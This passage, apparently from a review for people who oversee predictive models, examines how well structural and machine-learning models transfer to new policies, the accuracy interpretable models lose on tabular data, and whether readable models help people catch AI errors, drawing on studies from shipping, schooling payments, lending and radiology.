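A value of 1 means that fitting the model elsewhere lost no accuracy. A third measure, transfer deterioration, divides the model's error when fitted elsewhere by its error after refitting, which shows how much collecting new data would help. Suppose a model has an error of 12 when fitted elsewhere and 8 when refitted, and the best available model has an error of 6. Its normalised transfer error is 12/6 = 2, and its transfer deterioration is 12/8 = 1.5.

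When the test subjects came from the same group as the training subjects, a random forest and another flexible method slightly outperformed the economic models in most groups. The order changed when the models were tested on new groups. Cumulative prospect theory, an economic model that allows people to misjudge probabilities and to treat losses differently from gains, had normalised transfer errors ranging from 1.02 at the 5th percentile to 2.62 at the 95th. The forest's ranged from 1.02 to 6.42, so its best cases were as good but its worst were much worse. These ranges should contain the error for a new group 81% of the time if the old and new groups are random draws from the same population of groups.

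The difference almost disappeared when the researchers used only groups that had faced the same lotteries. The forest predicted well for new people, but not for new lotteries. If it has data only on prizes up to $100, it can only average the answers that people gave to those smaller lotteries, so it might predict about $25 for an even chance of $1,000. The simple economic formula with α = 0.5 gives $250, which may be wrong for these people but at least grows with the prize. On this evidence, an overseer who expects new people to face familiar choices would have little reason to give up the forest.

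*Modeling Shipping Emissions* (Kasahara, Peters and Xu, 2026) found a similar result for ship engines. It used data on bulk carriers, which carry cargo such as coal and ore, to predict the fuel use of container ships, and vice versa. Container ships are faster and have different hulls and engines. Engineering formulas with one or two fitted numbers came within a few percent of total fuel use in both directions. More flexible models generally had larger errors, and the pure machine-learning models did worst.

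In *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, Wenli Xu (2026) simulated whole economies, which made it possible to control how far conditions moved. The simulations used DSGE models, a type of structural model that central banks use, in which households and firms plan ahead and respond to random shocks. Xu trained several neural networks and a linear regression to predict the next quarter from the current one, using data from ordinary conditions under one policy. In the simplest economy, their errors in ordinary quarters were below 0.1, measured in units of each variable's normal variation. After shocks five times the normal size, the error of a transformer, the type of network used in language models, rose to 3.8.

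How well the models predicted after a policy change depended on whether the policy pushed the economy outside the range of the training data. In three of the economies, the policy kept conditions within a narrower range than before, and every model's error stayed below 0.3. In another, the policy made it cheaper to start a firm, which raised the number of firms from about 8.7 to 12.4, well outside the training data, and errors ranged from 13 to 19. The simplest model, a linear regression, did worst there, which suggests that a simple model also needs the right structure.

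Xu's structural models generated the data used in these tests, so the models could not be wrong. The results show how learned models fail, but not whether a central bank's model would forecast a real change correctly.

Xu also used the structural model to generate new training data for the networks, covering large shocks and a range of policies, without increasing the number of examples. This cut the transformer's error after the firm-entry policy from 15.1 to 0.3. The policies in the test lay within the range used for training, so the network no longer had to extrapolate. However, the retrained transformer was less precise in ordinary quarters and, in the firm-entry economy, did worse after large shocks. A network trained this way would also reproduce any mistakes the structural model makes about conditions for which no real records exist to correct them.

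### The right level and the wrong response

Most of these tests measure how close a forecast is to the actual level of an outcome. A policy decision also depends on the response, which is how much the policy changes the outcome. A model can be accurate about the level and badly wrong about the response, as happened with forecasts of school attendance in Mexico.

In the late 1990s, the Progresa programme ran a trial in 506 rural Mexican villages. In 320 of them, poor families received money for each child in certain grades who attended school at least 85% of the time. The payments averaged about a quarter of household income. Todd and Wolpin built a structural model of families' decisions about schooling and having children. They estimated it from families who had received no payments, then forecast attendance among those who had. *Evaluating Conditional Cash Transfer Policies with Machine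 Learning Methods* (Chen, 2018) tested five machine-learning methods on the same task.

The structural model's predictions were within two percentage points of actual attendance for six of the eight groups of children. It overestimated attendance by 7 to 8 points among older children who had finished primary school but fallen behind. Its average error was 2.8 points, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the machine-learning methods, though the samples differed slightly. Chen concluded that the payments had done little to undermine the flexible predictors, despite the Lucas critique.

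That conclusion is too favourable to two of the methods, both single decision trees. Neither captured any effect of household income, so the payments could not change their forecasts. Among girls aged 12 to 15 who were behind in school, attendance in the villages with payments rose from 62.6% in 1997, before the money arrived, to 70.7% in 1998, while in the other villages it stayed at about 57%. One of the trees predicted 73.4% for the girls in the villages with payments, an error of less than three points, but it would have predicted the same figure if nobody had been paid. It therefore implied that the programme had no effect, while the trial suggests an effect of about eight points.

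This tree used only six inputs, so an overseer who read it could have seen that income was missing. The problem did not show up in the forecast error.

The structural model did better in a longer exercise. Chen simulated each family's decisions from marriage to its last survey, feeding predicted incomes, births and school failures into the following years. The errors of Todd and Wolpin's model stayed within about 10 points, while some machine-learning models were off by as much as 30, largely because they predicted income and births poorly and the errors built up. However, this exercise tested how well the models reconstructed family histories, not how well they forecast the effects of a new policy.

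Models can also be scored by the decisions they would lead to. In *Evaluating Ex Ante Counterfactual Predictions Using Ex Post Causal Inference*, Gechter, Samii and colleagues (2019) used the Mexican trial and data on Moroccan children who received no payments to recommend which children in Morocco should be offered payments. Each method recommended a payment if the predicted gain in enrolment was worth the cost. The researchers then used a randomised trial in Morocco to estimate how much good each set of recommendations would have done. Methods that made the same recommendations got the same score, so predicting the level of enrolment more accurately didn't help a method unless it changed the recommendations.

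A structural model and a very simple rule predicted best. The rule assumed that Moroccan children would respond like Mexican children of the same age and sex. A more flexible structural model did worse. So did a type of random forest, apparently because it had found differences between children that were peculiar to Mexico. These results are preliminary and come from one pair of countries, but they show that a method can transfer well without modelling behaviour.

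Kasahara and colleagues looked for the same problem in ship emissions, where a regulator might want ships to slow down. In the standard engineering formula, the power a ship's main engine needs is proportional to the cube of the ship's speed. Voyage time is proportional to 1/speed, so if engine efficiency stays constant, fuel use per voyage is roughly proportional to speed squared. Sailing 10% slower should then cut the main engine's fuel use by about 19%, since 0.9² = 0.81.

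The researchers trained models on fuel use that ships had reported to the European Union for 2019 and 2020, then predicted the total for 2021. The standard formula's total was 6.5% too high for bulk carriers, while every fitted model came within a few percent. When the researchers lowered the speeds in the data, the fuel use predicted by the pure machine-learning models hardly changed. They also rebuilt a model that the OECD had used for its shipping emissions database until 2025, and its predictions for bulk carriers did not change with speed.

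Suppose a bulk carrier with a capacity of 60,000 tonnes burns 600 tonnes of fuel in its main engine on a 20-day voyage. Kasahara and colleagues price fuel at $600 a tonne and carbon dioxide at $190 a tonne. Each tonne of fuel produces 3.114 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so saving a tonne of fuel is worth about $1,192. They value cargo at $100 a tonne and each day of delay at 0.6% of the cargo's value. Sailing 10% slower adds 2.2 days, which costs $80,000.

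| Predicted fall in fuel use | Fuel saved | Value of fuel and carbon saved | Net benefit of slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% (engineering formula) | 114 tonnes | $136,000 | $56,000 |
| 2% (nearly flat response) | 12 tonnes | $14,000 | −$66,000 |

Both models could have predicted the original 600 tonnes exactly. In the study's own calculation for bulk carriers, slowing down paid off under the engineering formula but not under the machine-learning models.

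A check for distribution shift would have given little warning. The researchers measured how far each record was from the observed data, using the inputs of one group of machine-learning models. They set a threshold distance that 5% of the observed records exceeded. After they lowered speeds by 10%, only 6% of the records exceeded it.

### Keeping speed out of the flexible part

An overseer may want the accuracy of machine learning for the level without its errors about the response. Kasahara and colleagues built a hybrid for this purpose:

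fuel = E(speed, ship) × g(other inputs).

Here E is the engineering formula and g is a machine-learned correction. To fit g, the researchers trained a flexible model to predict the logarithm of reported fuel use minus the logarithm of the formula's prediction. They did not give g the ship's speed or anything derived from it, including the formula's own prediction. They also left out the share of time spent in port, because that share changes when a ship spends longer at sea.

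If the formula predicts 1,000 tonnes and g is 0.94, the hybrid predicts 940. When the ship slows by 10%, the formula's prediction falls to 810 and the hybrid's to 761. Both fall by 19%, as they would for any value of g. When the researchers let the correction use speed, it relearned part of the relationship and weakened the predicted response to speed. They also built a version that adds the correction instead of multiplying by it, which preserves the fall in tonnes but not the percentage fall.

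This design would let an overseer check how the model responds to speed without understanding the flexible part. The overseer would still need to confirm that none of g's inputs depends on speed, and to assume that the correction remains valid at speeds nobody has observed. If the formula is wrong about speed, the hybrid will be wrong too, however much data it has.

The hybrids predicted total fuel use no better than their structural parts did alone. The two models that came closest on both level and response used no machine learning. One was the engineering formula multiplied by a single fitted number, and the other was a regression with a restriction taken from engineering.

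### When the structure is wrong

The ship study had no record of how much fuel the same voyages would have used at lower speeds. Kasahara and colleagues therefore treated the engineering formula as the correct description of how fuel use responds to speed, but some of their own evidence casts doubt on the formula.

They fitted a structural regression that kept the formula's equations but estimated how engine efficiency varies with load, which is the share of maximum power in use. Fuel per unit of power was

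s(w) = β₁ + β₂w + β₃w²,

where w is the load. This regression was among the most accurate for total fuel use. But for bulk carriers the estimated s(w) fell so steeply as load rose that fuel per mile hardly depended on speed. Like the machine-learning models, it implied that slowing down did not pay.

Engineers expect engines to be most efficient at 78% of maximum power, so the curve should be flat there. Imposing this condition sets β₂ = −1.56β₃ and brings the response back close to the formula's, but statistical tests rejected the restriction for both types of ship. The researchers say the restricted regression matches the theory because it cannot produce a flat response, not because the data support the theory.

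Other results conflict with the formula. When the researchers held back the slowest or fastest quarter of bulk carriers, models that estimated the effect of speed predicted those ships better than models that fixed it in advance, though the formula did well for container ships. When the researchers allowed for waves, the restricted regression's estimated response to lower speeds fell to about a third of its original size. They also cite a study of a small tanker fleet, in which the cube law held near the ships' design speed but fuel use responded less to speed at their usual speeds.

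They investigated whether extrapolation, measurement error or overlap between the regression's inputs caused the flat responses, but none fully explained them. The study shows that models with similar accuracy can support opposite policies, but not which policy is right. An overseer who chose the restricted regression would therefore be trusting engineering theory over the reported fuel data.

The hospital logit may lead an authority to approve a harmful merger. Raval and colleagues report that in their earlier work, econometric models often underestimated how many patients moved to the most popular alternative after a disaster. If the two merging hospitals are each other's main alternative, such a model would understate how much they compete.

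A model can also fail when its theory is right but its calculations are too rough. Xu tested a linear approximation to the true model of one economy. The approximation works well close to normal conditions, but after very large shocks its error was about 0.8, compared with less than 0.4 for a small neural network that contained no economic theory.

### Rules that people can game

Sometimes the overseer's own demands change the conditions. If a lender has to publish its scoring rule, and the rule favours people who make many phone calls, applicants can make more calls. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured how much disclosure reduces accuracy and tested a structural method for limiting the loss.

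Suppose a person would normally make n calls a week, and a rule adds β shillings to their loan or payment for each call. Changing behaviour takes effort, which the researchers represent as a cost of (c/2)(x − n)² for making x calls. The person gains most by choosing

x = n + β/c.

With a reward of 12 shillings per call, someone with c = 4 makes three extra calls, and someone with c = 1 makes twelve. If everyone made three extra calls, the lender could subtract three. Because c differs between people, two people who would both normally make 10 calls now make 13 and 22, and the lender mistakes the one who finds it easier to fake calls for the better borrower.

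A standard regression chooses the weights that best fit people's normal behaviour. The robust method first estimates how hard each behaviour is to fake and how much this varies between people. It then chooses the weights that should give the smallest error after people respond to them. The researchers illustrated the difference with a simulation designed so that gaming would do great harm.

| Rule | Squared error on training data | Squared error in use |
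|---|---|---|
| Standard regression | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| Retrained once on gamed data | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| Retrained again | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| Robust rule | 7.27 | 6.86 |

Retraining did not solve the problem, because people gamed each new rule differently. An overseer who compared the rules on held-out training records would have rejected the robust one, because its error was 29 times the standard regression's.

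The field experiment used a phone app modelled on those that lenders in Kenya use to score borrowers. The researchers recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi and recorded how they used their phones. In some weeks they offered randomly chosen rewards for single behaviours, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call, to learn how easily people could change them. Texts were easier to fake than calls, and outgoing calls were easier to fake than incoming ones. Later, the researchers offered up to 1,000 shillings to participants whom the app classified as, for example, high earners, and varied how much they told participants about the classification rule.

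Disclosure reduced the performance of the standard rules by 23% and of the robust rules by 9.3%, so the robust method removed about 59% of the performance loss. The standard error of that 59% estimate is 18.7 percentage points, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 96%. The robust rules were also more accurate on average when people had an incentive to game them.

These gains required weeks of experiments to learn how people respond. Björkegren and colleagues warn that the rule could perform much worse in practice if the assumptions about those responses are wrong. They compared linear rules only with other linear rules, so their result does not show how much accuracy a lender would lose by replacing a secret neural network with a published rule.

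Keeping a rule secret may not protect it for long. The researchers cite a news report of a scam artist who used 30 SIM cards to work out how a lender's algorithm approved loans, then took $30,000 in a day.

### Where structure helped

The structural models' advantage depended more on whether the earlier data still covered the new cases than on how much had changed. The forest had no special difficulty with new people facing familiar lotteries, and in Mexico the flexible predictors forecast attendance slightly better even after a large new payment. The structural approach did better for unfamiliar lotteries and for applicants who had learned the lender's rule. When hospitals closed, the forest's lead over the logit shrank among the patients most likely to have used them. It disappeared only at Sumter, among patients with at least a 50% chance of having gone there.

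The structure also helped only if it was right about what had changed. Assumptions about travel time became more useful when a hospital closed, and estimates of how easily people could fake their behaviour were useful when a rule became public. For ships, the relevant assumption was the effect of speed, on which the formula and the data disagreed. The linear regression in Xu's firm-entry economy and the Mexican decision trees showed that being simple was not enough.

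There is less evidence on how well models predict responses than on how well they predict levels. Kasahara and colleagues had to compare their models' responses with a formula, and Xu's economies followed the structural model by design. In Morocco, where researchers could check predicted responses against a randomised trial, a structural model and a simple extrapolation tied for best. An overseer who is told that a structural model will forecast a new policy's effect should therefore ask whether anyone has compared the model's predicted response with what happened after a similar change.

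## How much accuracy do interpretable models lose on tabular data?

Hospitals and courts usually want predictions about people much like those in their past records. These records are tabular, with a row for each person and a column for each fact, such as age or blood pressure. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people who make such decisions should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain black boxes. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) proposes interpretable models as the default for many high-stakes decisions, and maintains that there is often no excuse for using anything else. If this is right, overseers usually lose almost no accuracy by choosing interpretable models for tabular data.

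### Why a simple, accurate model might exist

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) outlines the theoretical argument for this view. It uses the Rashomon set, the set of models that fit the same data about equally well. The argument assumes that the Rashomon set for a class of complicated models, such as high-degree polynomials, is large enough to contain a good model f and every other model within a distance r of f. It also assumes that every complicated model is within r of some model from a simpler class, such as short decision trees. A simpler model within r of f is then in the Rashomon set, so it is about as accurate as the complicated models there.

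For example, suppose a patient's chance of dying equals a severity score x, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The exact model predicts x. A simpler model cuts the scale into k equal steps and predicts the midpoint of each, which adds 1/(12k²) to the average squared error. Patients either die or survive, so even the exact model has an average squared error of 1/6, or about 0.167. If an overseer accepts any model whose error is within 5% of that, four steps are enough, because they add 0.0052 and the overseer allows up to 0.0083.

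This result depends heavily on noise. If x determined the outcome exactly, the exact model would have no error, so a margin of 5% of its error would also be zero, and no number of steps would be enough. Death and reoffending are noisy outcomes, which helps Rudin's case.

Nobody could reliably tell the four-step model from the exact one with data from 200 patients, but the difference would be easy to detect with data from two million. A hospital system making millions of decisions might care about that difference.

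The simple model may also be too big to read. Cutting each of ten inputs into four steps creates 4¹⁰ combinations, more than a million. But if the effects of the inputs add up, ten curves with four steps each need only 40 numbers. Under the theory, a readable model is therefore likely when outcomes are noisy and the inputs act mostly separately. The theory doesn't establish that either condition holds for a particular dataset, so the size of the accuracy gap has to be measured.

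### How an explainable boosting machine works

An explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is an additive model built from very small decision trees. Training starts by predicting the average outcome. The algorithm then fits a tree to the errors using only one input, such as age, and adds a fraction of that tree's prediction to the model. It fits the next tree to the remaining errors using only blood pressure, and so on through the inputs. It may repeat this cycle thousands of times.

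Each tree uses one input, so all the age trees add up to a single curve for age, and the analyst can discard the trees and keep the curve. The algorithm can then search for pairs of inputs whose joint effect the curves miss, and add a two-way chart for each of the most important pairs. The full model is

score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ).

For a yes-or-no outcome, the predicted probability is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Suppose a patient's score starts at −2.0, then age adds 0.9, low blood pressure adds 0.3 and a history of asthma subtracts 0.3. The total is −1.1, which gives a 25% risk of death, and a doctor can check every step.

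Ordinary boosted trees, such as LightGBM and XGBoost, also correct earlier errors, but each of their trees can combine many inputs, so they have no separate curve for age. The EBM loses accuracy where three or more inputs interact, or where it has left out an important pair.

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues fitted an early model of this kind to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. Its AUC was about 0.86, slightly better than a random forest's 0.85. Its term for asthma lowered the predicted risk, the same mistake that had worried researchers in the 1990s. This time the mistake was visible in an accurate model, and the researchers could delete or redraw the term without retraining anything else. In the example above, deleting the term would raise the patient's predicted risk from 25% to 31%.

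A test on held-out records would have counted that correction as a loss of accuracy, because the asthmatic patients in those records had received intensive care, which made the lower risk estimate more accurate for them. An overseer who measures the accuracy gap on such data can therefore penalise the interpretable model for a correction that makes it safer.

### Comparisons with older black boxes

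Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned all the models extensively, in 68,500 runs, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Choosing an interpretable model therefore does not always reduce accuracy, though it may still do so in some cases.

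*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2026) reviewed 143 papers that had tried both kinds of model on a total of 430 datasets, and similarly found that neither was consistently better. The networks tended to do better on datasets that were larger or had more inputs, as the Rashomon argument would suggest, though this advantage narrowed over time. Many of the papers gave incomplete details of their data or networks, which makes it harder to tell why one kind of model did better than the other.

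*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares 16 interpretable methods using 216 datasets. It includes no black boxes, so it cannot measure the accuracy gap, but it is useful for deciding which interpretable models to include in a comparison. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, did best at predicting numerical outcomes. No method was consistently ahead for yes-or-no outcomes, so an overseer who tries only one interpretable classifier may overestimate the accuracy gap. Methods that search for especially compact models took much longer to train.

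### The gap in late 2026

Black-box models have improved since most of these comparisons. The leading ones are now tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on many tables, often artificial ones. A user gives the network the labelled rows of a new table, and it predicts the labels of the remaining rows without further training. Researchers call this in-context learning.

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, set up a public leaderboard using 51 datasets that they selected by hand from 1,053. It includes the EBM. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduce the results as of October 2026, when the leaderboard covered 99 versions of models. One of its measures is improvability, which *TabICLv2* (2026) defines for each dataset as

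improvability = (model's error − lowest error of any model) / model's error × 100%.

A model with an error of 10 has an improvability of 20% if the best model on the same dataset has an error of 8. Lower is better, and the leaderboard averages this figure over all the datasets. The last three models in the table below are versions that the benchmark's developers tuned and then combined into ensembles.

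| Model | All 51 datasets | Numerical outcomes | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 (foundation model) | 3.3% | 1.0% | 4.1% |
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 4.4% | 0.7% | 5.7% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 17.1% | 10.6% | 19.3% |
| EBM | 20.6% | 16.4% | 22.1% |
| Linear model | 33.8% | 38.7% | 32.1% |

If every dataset had the average gap, the EBM's error would be about 4% higher than LightGBM's but 22% higher than LimiX-2's. The linear model's would be 46% higher than LimiX-2's. Two years earlier, an overseer might reasonably have treated boosted trees as the best available model and concluded that an EBM was only slightly less accurate. The gap between the EBM and the best available model has since grown because other models improved.

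The leaderboard also gives each model an Elo rating, which measures how often it beats other models, regardless of the margin. The ratings imply that LightGBM would beat the EBM on about 71% of datasets and LimiX-2 would beat it on about 98%. A loss this consistent is unlikely to be luck, though it may be small on any one dataset.

The EBM's figures may slightly overstate how well a human-readable EBM performs. Erickson and colleagues average several fitted copies of the EBM, as they do by default for every model except the foundation models. When the outcome is a number, the average is still a sum of curves. Averaging predicted probabilities doesn't preserve that form, so the resulting classifier is harder to read than a single EBM.

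### When a large percentage means very little

Improvability can make a trivial difference look serious when every model is nearly perfect. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) tested models on several clinical datasets, including a set of fetal heart recordings on which the foundation model TabPFN-3 scored 0.998 and XGBoost scored 0.997, where 1 is perfect. If the error is the distance from 1, XGBoost has an improvability of 33%, even though the difference between the two scores is no larger than the variation between runs.

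The order reversed on MIMIC, a database of hospital patients that includes intensive-care records, where XGBoost scored 0.819 and TabPFN-3 scored 0.792. That difference is 27 times as large, but TabPFN-3's improvability is only 13%. XGBoost also did better on eICU, another intensive-care database, scoring 0.792 to TabPFN-3's 0.759. Neither model is readable, so these results do not show how much a readable one would lose. But a hospital that compared its readable model only with TabPFN-3, the newer type of black box, would have underestimated the gap on both databases.

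*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) compares the accuracy of readable and opaque classifiers on four collections of datasets. CatBoost is another boosted-tree model, and TabICLv2 is a foundation model.

| Average accuracy | CC-18 (69 datasets) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
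| Logistic regression | 76.4% | 80.6% | 73.8% | 78.0% |
| EBM | 84.0% | 86.5% | 77.9% | 82.5% |
| CatBoost | 84.9% | 86.6% | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| TabICLv2 | 87.2% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 83.9% |

The EBM was within one percentage point of CatBoost on three of the four collections. It was between 1.4 and 5.1 points behind TabICLv2. On TabArena-Lite, the 1.5-point difference would mean about 150 more mistakes in 10,000 decisions. How much harm those mistakes would cause depends on the decision. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess have studied this question in consumer lending.

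Eisenberg and colleagues used at most 1,600 training rows per dataset. The earlier review found that flexible models benefit from more data, so the EBM might fall further behind CatBoost on full-sized datasets. The EBM also did worse when the outcome was a number. On 119 such datasets, its typical error was 0.60 of the outcome's standard deviation, compared with 0.54 for CatBoost and 0.48 for TabICLv2.

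### Harder tests and noisier outcomes

TabArena tests models on rows held back at random, which suits a model that will be used on more cases of the same kind. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced BeyondArena, a collection of 142 datasets that also covers other uses. Some of its tests hold back later records, and others hold back whole groups, such as all the patients from one hospital. When it was published in June 2026, the open foundation models it tested did well on small datasets but worse than older methods on grouped and very large ones.

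By October, newer foundation models led the overall table. On the 44 datasets with numerical outcomes, Cheng and colleagues report an improvability of 3.52% for Kumo-Tabular, the leader, 7.86% for LightGBM and 24.48% for the tuned, ensembled linear model. The last figure reflects the loss from requiring a linear model, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the loss from requiring interpretability. The October table does not include the EBM. In Eisenberg and colleagues' smaller test on BeyondArena's classification datasets, the EBM closed about three-quarters of the gap between logistic regression and TabICLv2.

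In criminal justice, even a very small linear model can match the accuracy of a commercial tool. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, studied COMPAS, a commercial tool with a secret formula that American courts use to assess defendants. COMPAS was about 65% accurate at predicting whether defendants in one Florida county would reoffend within two years. A logistic regression that used only age and number of previous convictions was about 67% accurate. A more flexible model with seven inputs did no better than COMPAS.

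This is good evidence that the courts gained no accuracy from COMPAS's secrecy. It is weaker evidence that no black box could do better, because COMPAS was one company's product and the researchers' other models had only a few inputs. But the outcome is very noisy, since predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right about 55% of the time. Rudin's argument is strongest under these conditions.

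### Borrowing accuracy from a foundation model

Some researchers are trying to close the remaining gap by using an opaque network to build a more readable prediction. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, kept most of a foundation model called TabICL but replaced its last stage with a weighted average of known outcomes:

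prediction = Σ wᵢyᵢ.

Here yᵢ is the outcome of past case i, such as 1 for a patient who died and 0 for one who survived. The weight wᵢ is larger for cases that resemble the new one. If three past patients have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first died, the predicted risk is 50%. A doctor could look up these patients and judge whether the comparison makes sense.

On 55 datasets, the best version of this model, KernelICL, was 82.88% accurate. TabICL was 83.33% accurate when it averaged many runs and 83.05% accurate in a single run. Miftachov and colleagues also gave TabICL an ordinary opaque final stage and trained it the same way as KernelICL. That model was 82.91% accurate, so making the final stage explicit lowered accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points.

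However, the most accurate versions spread their weights over many past cases. The number of equally weighted cases that would give the same spread averaged 12% to 29% of the training data, depending on the version. With 10,000 past patients, that would be roughly 1,200 to 2,900 people, far too many for a doctor to check. Most of the accuracy loss appeared only when the researchers made the explanation short enough to use by limiting the model to five past cases, which lowered accuracy to 81.28%.

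Eisenberg and colleagues' tests were less favourable to KernelICL. On the CC-18 collection, it was about 82.6% accurate, worse than the EBM and 4.6 points behind TabICLv2, a newer version of the network that KernelICL builds on. On TabArena-Lite, KernelICL's best version was only half a point behind TabICLv2.

The list of similar cases also does not show why the model rated them as similar. The network converts each patient's record into an embedding, a set of 512 numbers that nobody can read as medical facts, and KernelICL compares these embeddings. In one check on a diabetes dataset, the researchers found that the five cases KernelICL chose were especially close to the new patient in blood glucose and body mass index, both established risk factors. KernelICL predicted correctly for 75.3% of the test patients, compared with 68.8% for a standard method that chose five neighbours from the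 original inputs. A check like this can make the embedding more credible, but it does not rule out that other cases were matched on an objectionable basis.

Eisenberg and colleagues' own method, TICL³, has a related limitation. It fits a linear model to the foundation model's predictions across the whole dataset, then fits a local correction using up to 400 past cases with similar embeddings. Adding the two sets of weights gives one linear formula for each person. TICL³'s accuracy was within 0.3 to 1.6 points of TabICLv2's on the four collections, closer than the EBM came on any of them.

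The formula shows exactly how the final score follows from the inputs, but not how those inputs influenced the choice of similar cases or the weights. As Eisenberg and colleagues point out, an input with a weight of zero can still affect the prediction. If a court used such a model, an overseer could see a weight of zero on race and wrongly conclude that race did not affect the score. To check, the overseer would have to change the entry for race and run the whole system again, as with any other black box.

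## Do people catch more errors when they can read the model?

An overseer who gives up accuracy for a readable model usually hopes that its users will catch more of its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 members of the public, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They gave two groups the same predictions, showed only one group how the model worked, and compared how well the groups corrected it. In three of the experiments, people who could see how the model worked were worse at correcting its large mistakes.

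### Too many bathrooms

Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression. Some had a version with two inputs, floor area and number of bathrooms, while others had one with eight. Within each group, some people saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. The two versions gave the same price for almost every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

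People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at predicting its price estimates. But on ordinary apartments they followed those estimates no more closely than people with the opaque eight-input model followed theirs. They reported more confidence in their model in the first experiment, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but not in the second.

The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. Its estimate for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms was therefore $700,000 higher than for the same apartment with one bathroom. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who could not. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who had no model made the best estimates.

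In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights no longer did worse than those who didn't. In the fourth, the researchers warned some participants that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning helped people correct the model, and among those warned, seeing the weights made no significant difference. The researchers suspect the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself.

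### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* separates the resulting errors into two kinds: errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

Training only partly protects people from following wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

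Effort partly explains why people miss errors even when they can read the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. Reading a model also takes work. Explanations tend to reduce over-reliance when they make checking an answer easier than solving the problem alone, and a list of eight weights may not do that.

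Governments often respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a person to review its decisions. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded from the research that people cannot reliably do what the policies require. He argues that the policies can make matters worse, because they give officials a reason to adopt a flawed algorithm without fixing it, and the reviewer may take the blame when it fails.

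Green would instead require agencies to justify an algorithm publicly before they adopt it, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works. His objection also applies to readable models, because an agency could publish a model's weights to reassure the public without testing whether its staff can use them to catch mistakes.

### Catching errors or following more advice

A test of whether people catch more errors when they can read the model has to count the errors they catch, because their overall accuracy can improve even if they catch fewer. Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. Without seeing how the model works, people accept 60 of the 80 correct answers and reject 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so they decide 70 cases correctly. When they can read the model, they accept 75 of the correct answers but reject only 8 of the wrong ones, so they decide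 83 cases correctly while catching two fewer errors.

| Reviewer | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions | AI errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without an explanation | 70% | 70% | 62 | 6 of 20 |
| Explanation increases trust | 90% | 90% | 74 | 2 of 20 |
| Explanation improves judgement | 75% | 30% | 74 | 14 of 20 |

Both explanations raise accuracy by 12 points, but only one of them makes the reviewer a better safeguard.

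Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found that people mostly responded by trusting the AI more. They asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications. Some participants could also see the two assessments. When the assessments agreed, seeing them made people more likely to follow the advice, even though the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. When the assessments disagreed, seeing them made no difference. Written explanations improved people's decisions, but again by making them follow more of the advice, both good and bad.

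Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found similar results for doctors but interpret them differently. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 radiologists diagnosed 20 cases, some with help from GPT-4, an old model by 2026. Those who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors identify the model's errors.

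The study's own figures give little support to the idea that reading the model's reasoning helps doctors catch its errors. When both the diagnosis and the accompanying text were wrong, doctors followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with the reasoning and 30.6% without it. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases compared with 75%. A statistical adjustment for this difference still favoured the reasoning, but there was no significant benefit in the cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format.

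The format can also do harm. Another group of radiologists saw a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. When the top diagnosis was wrong, they followed it 63% to 80% of the time.

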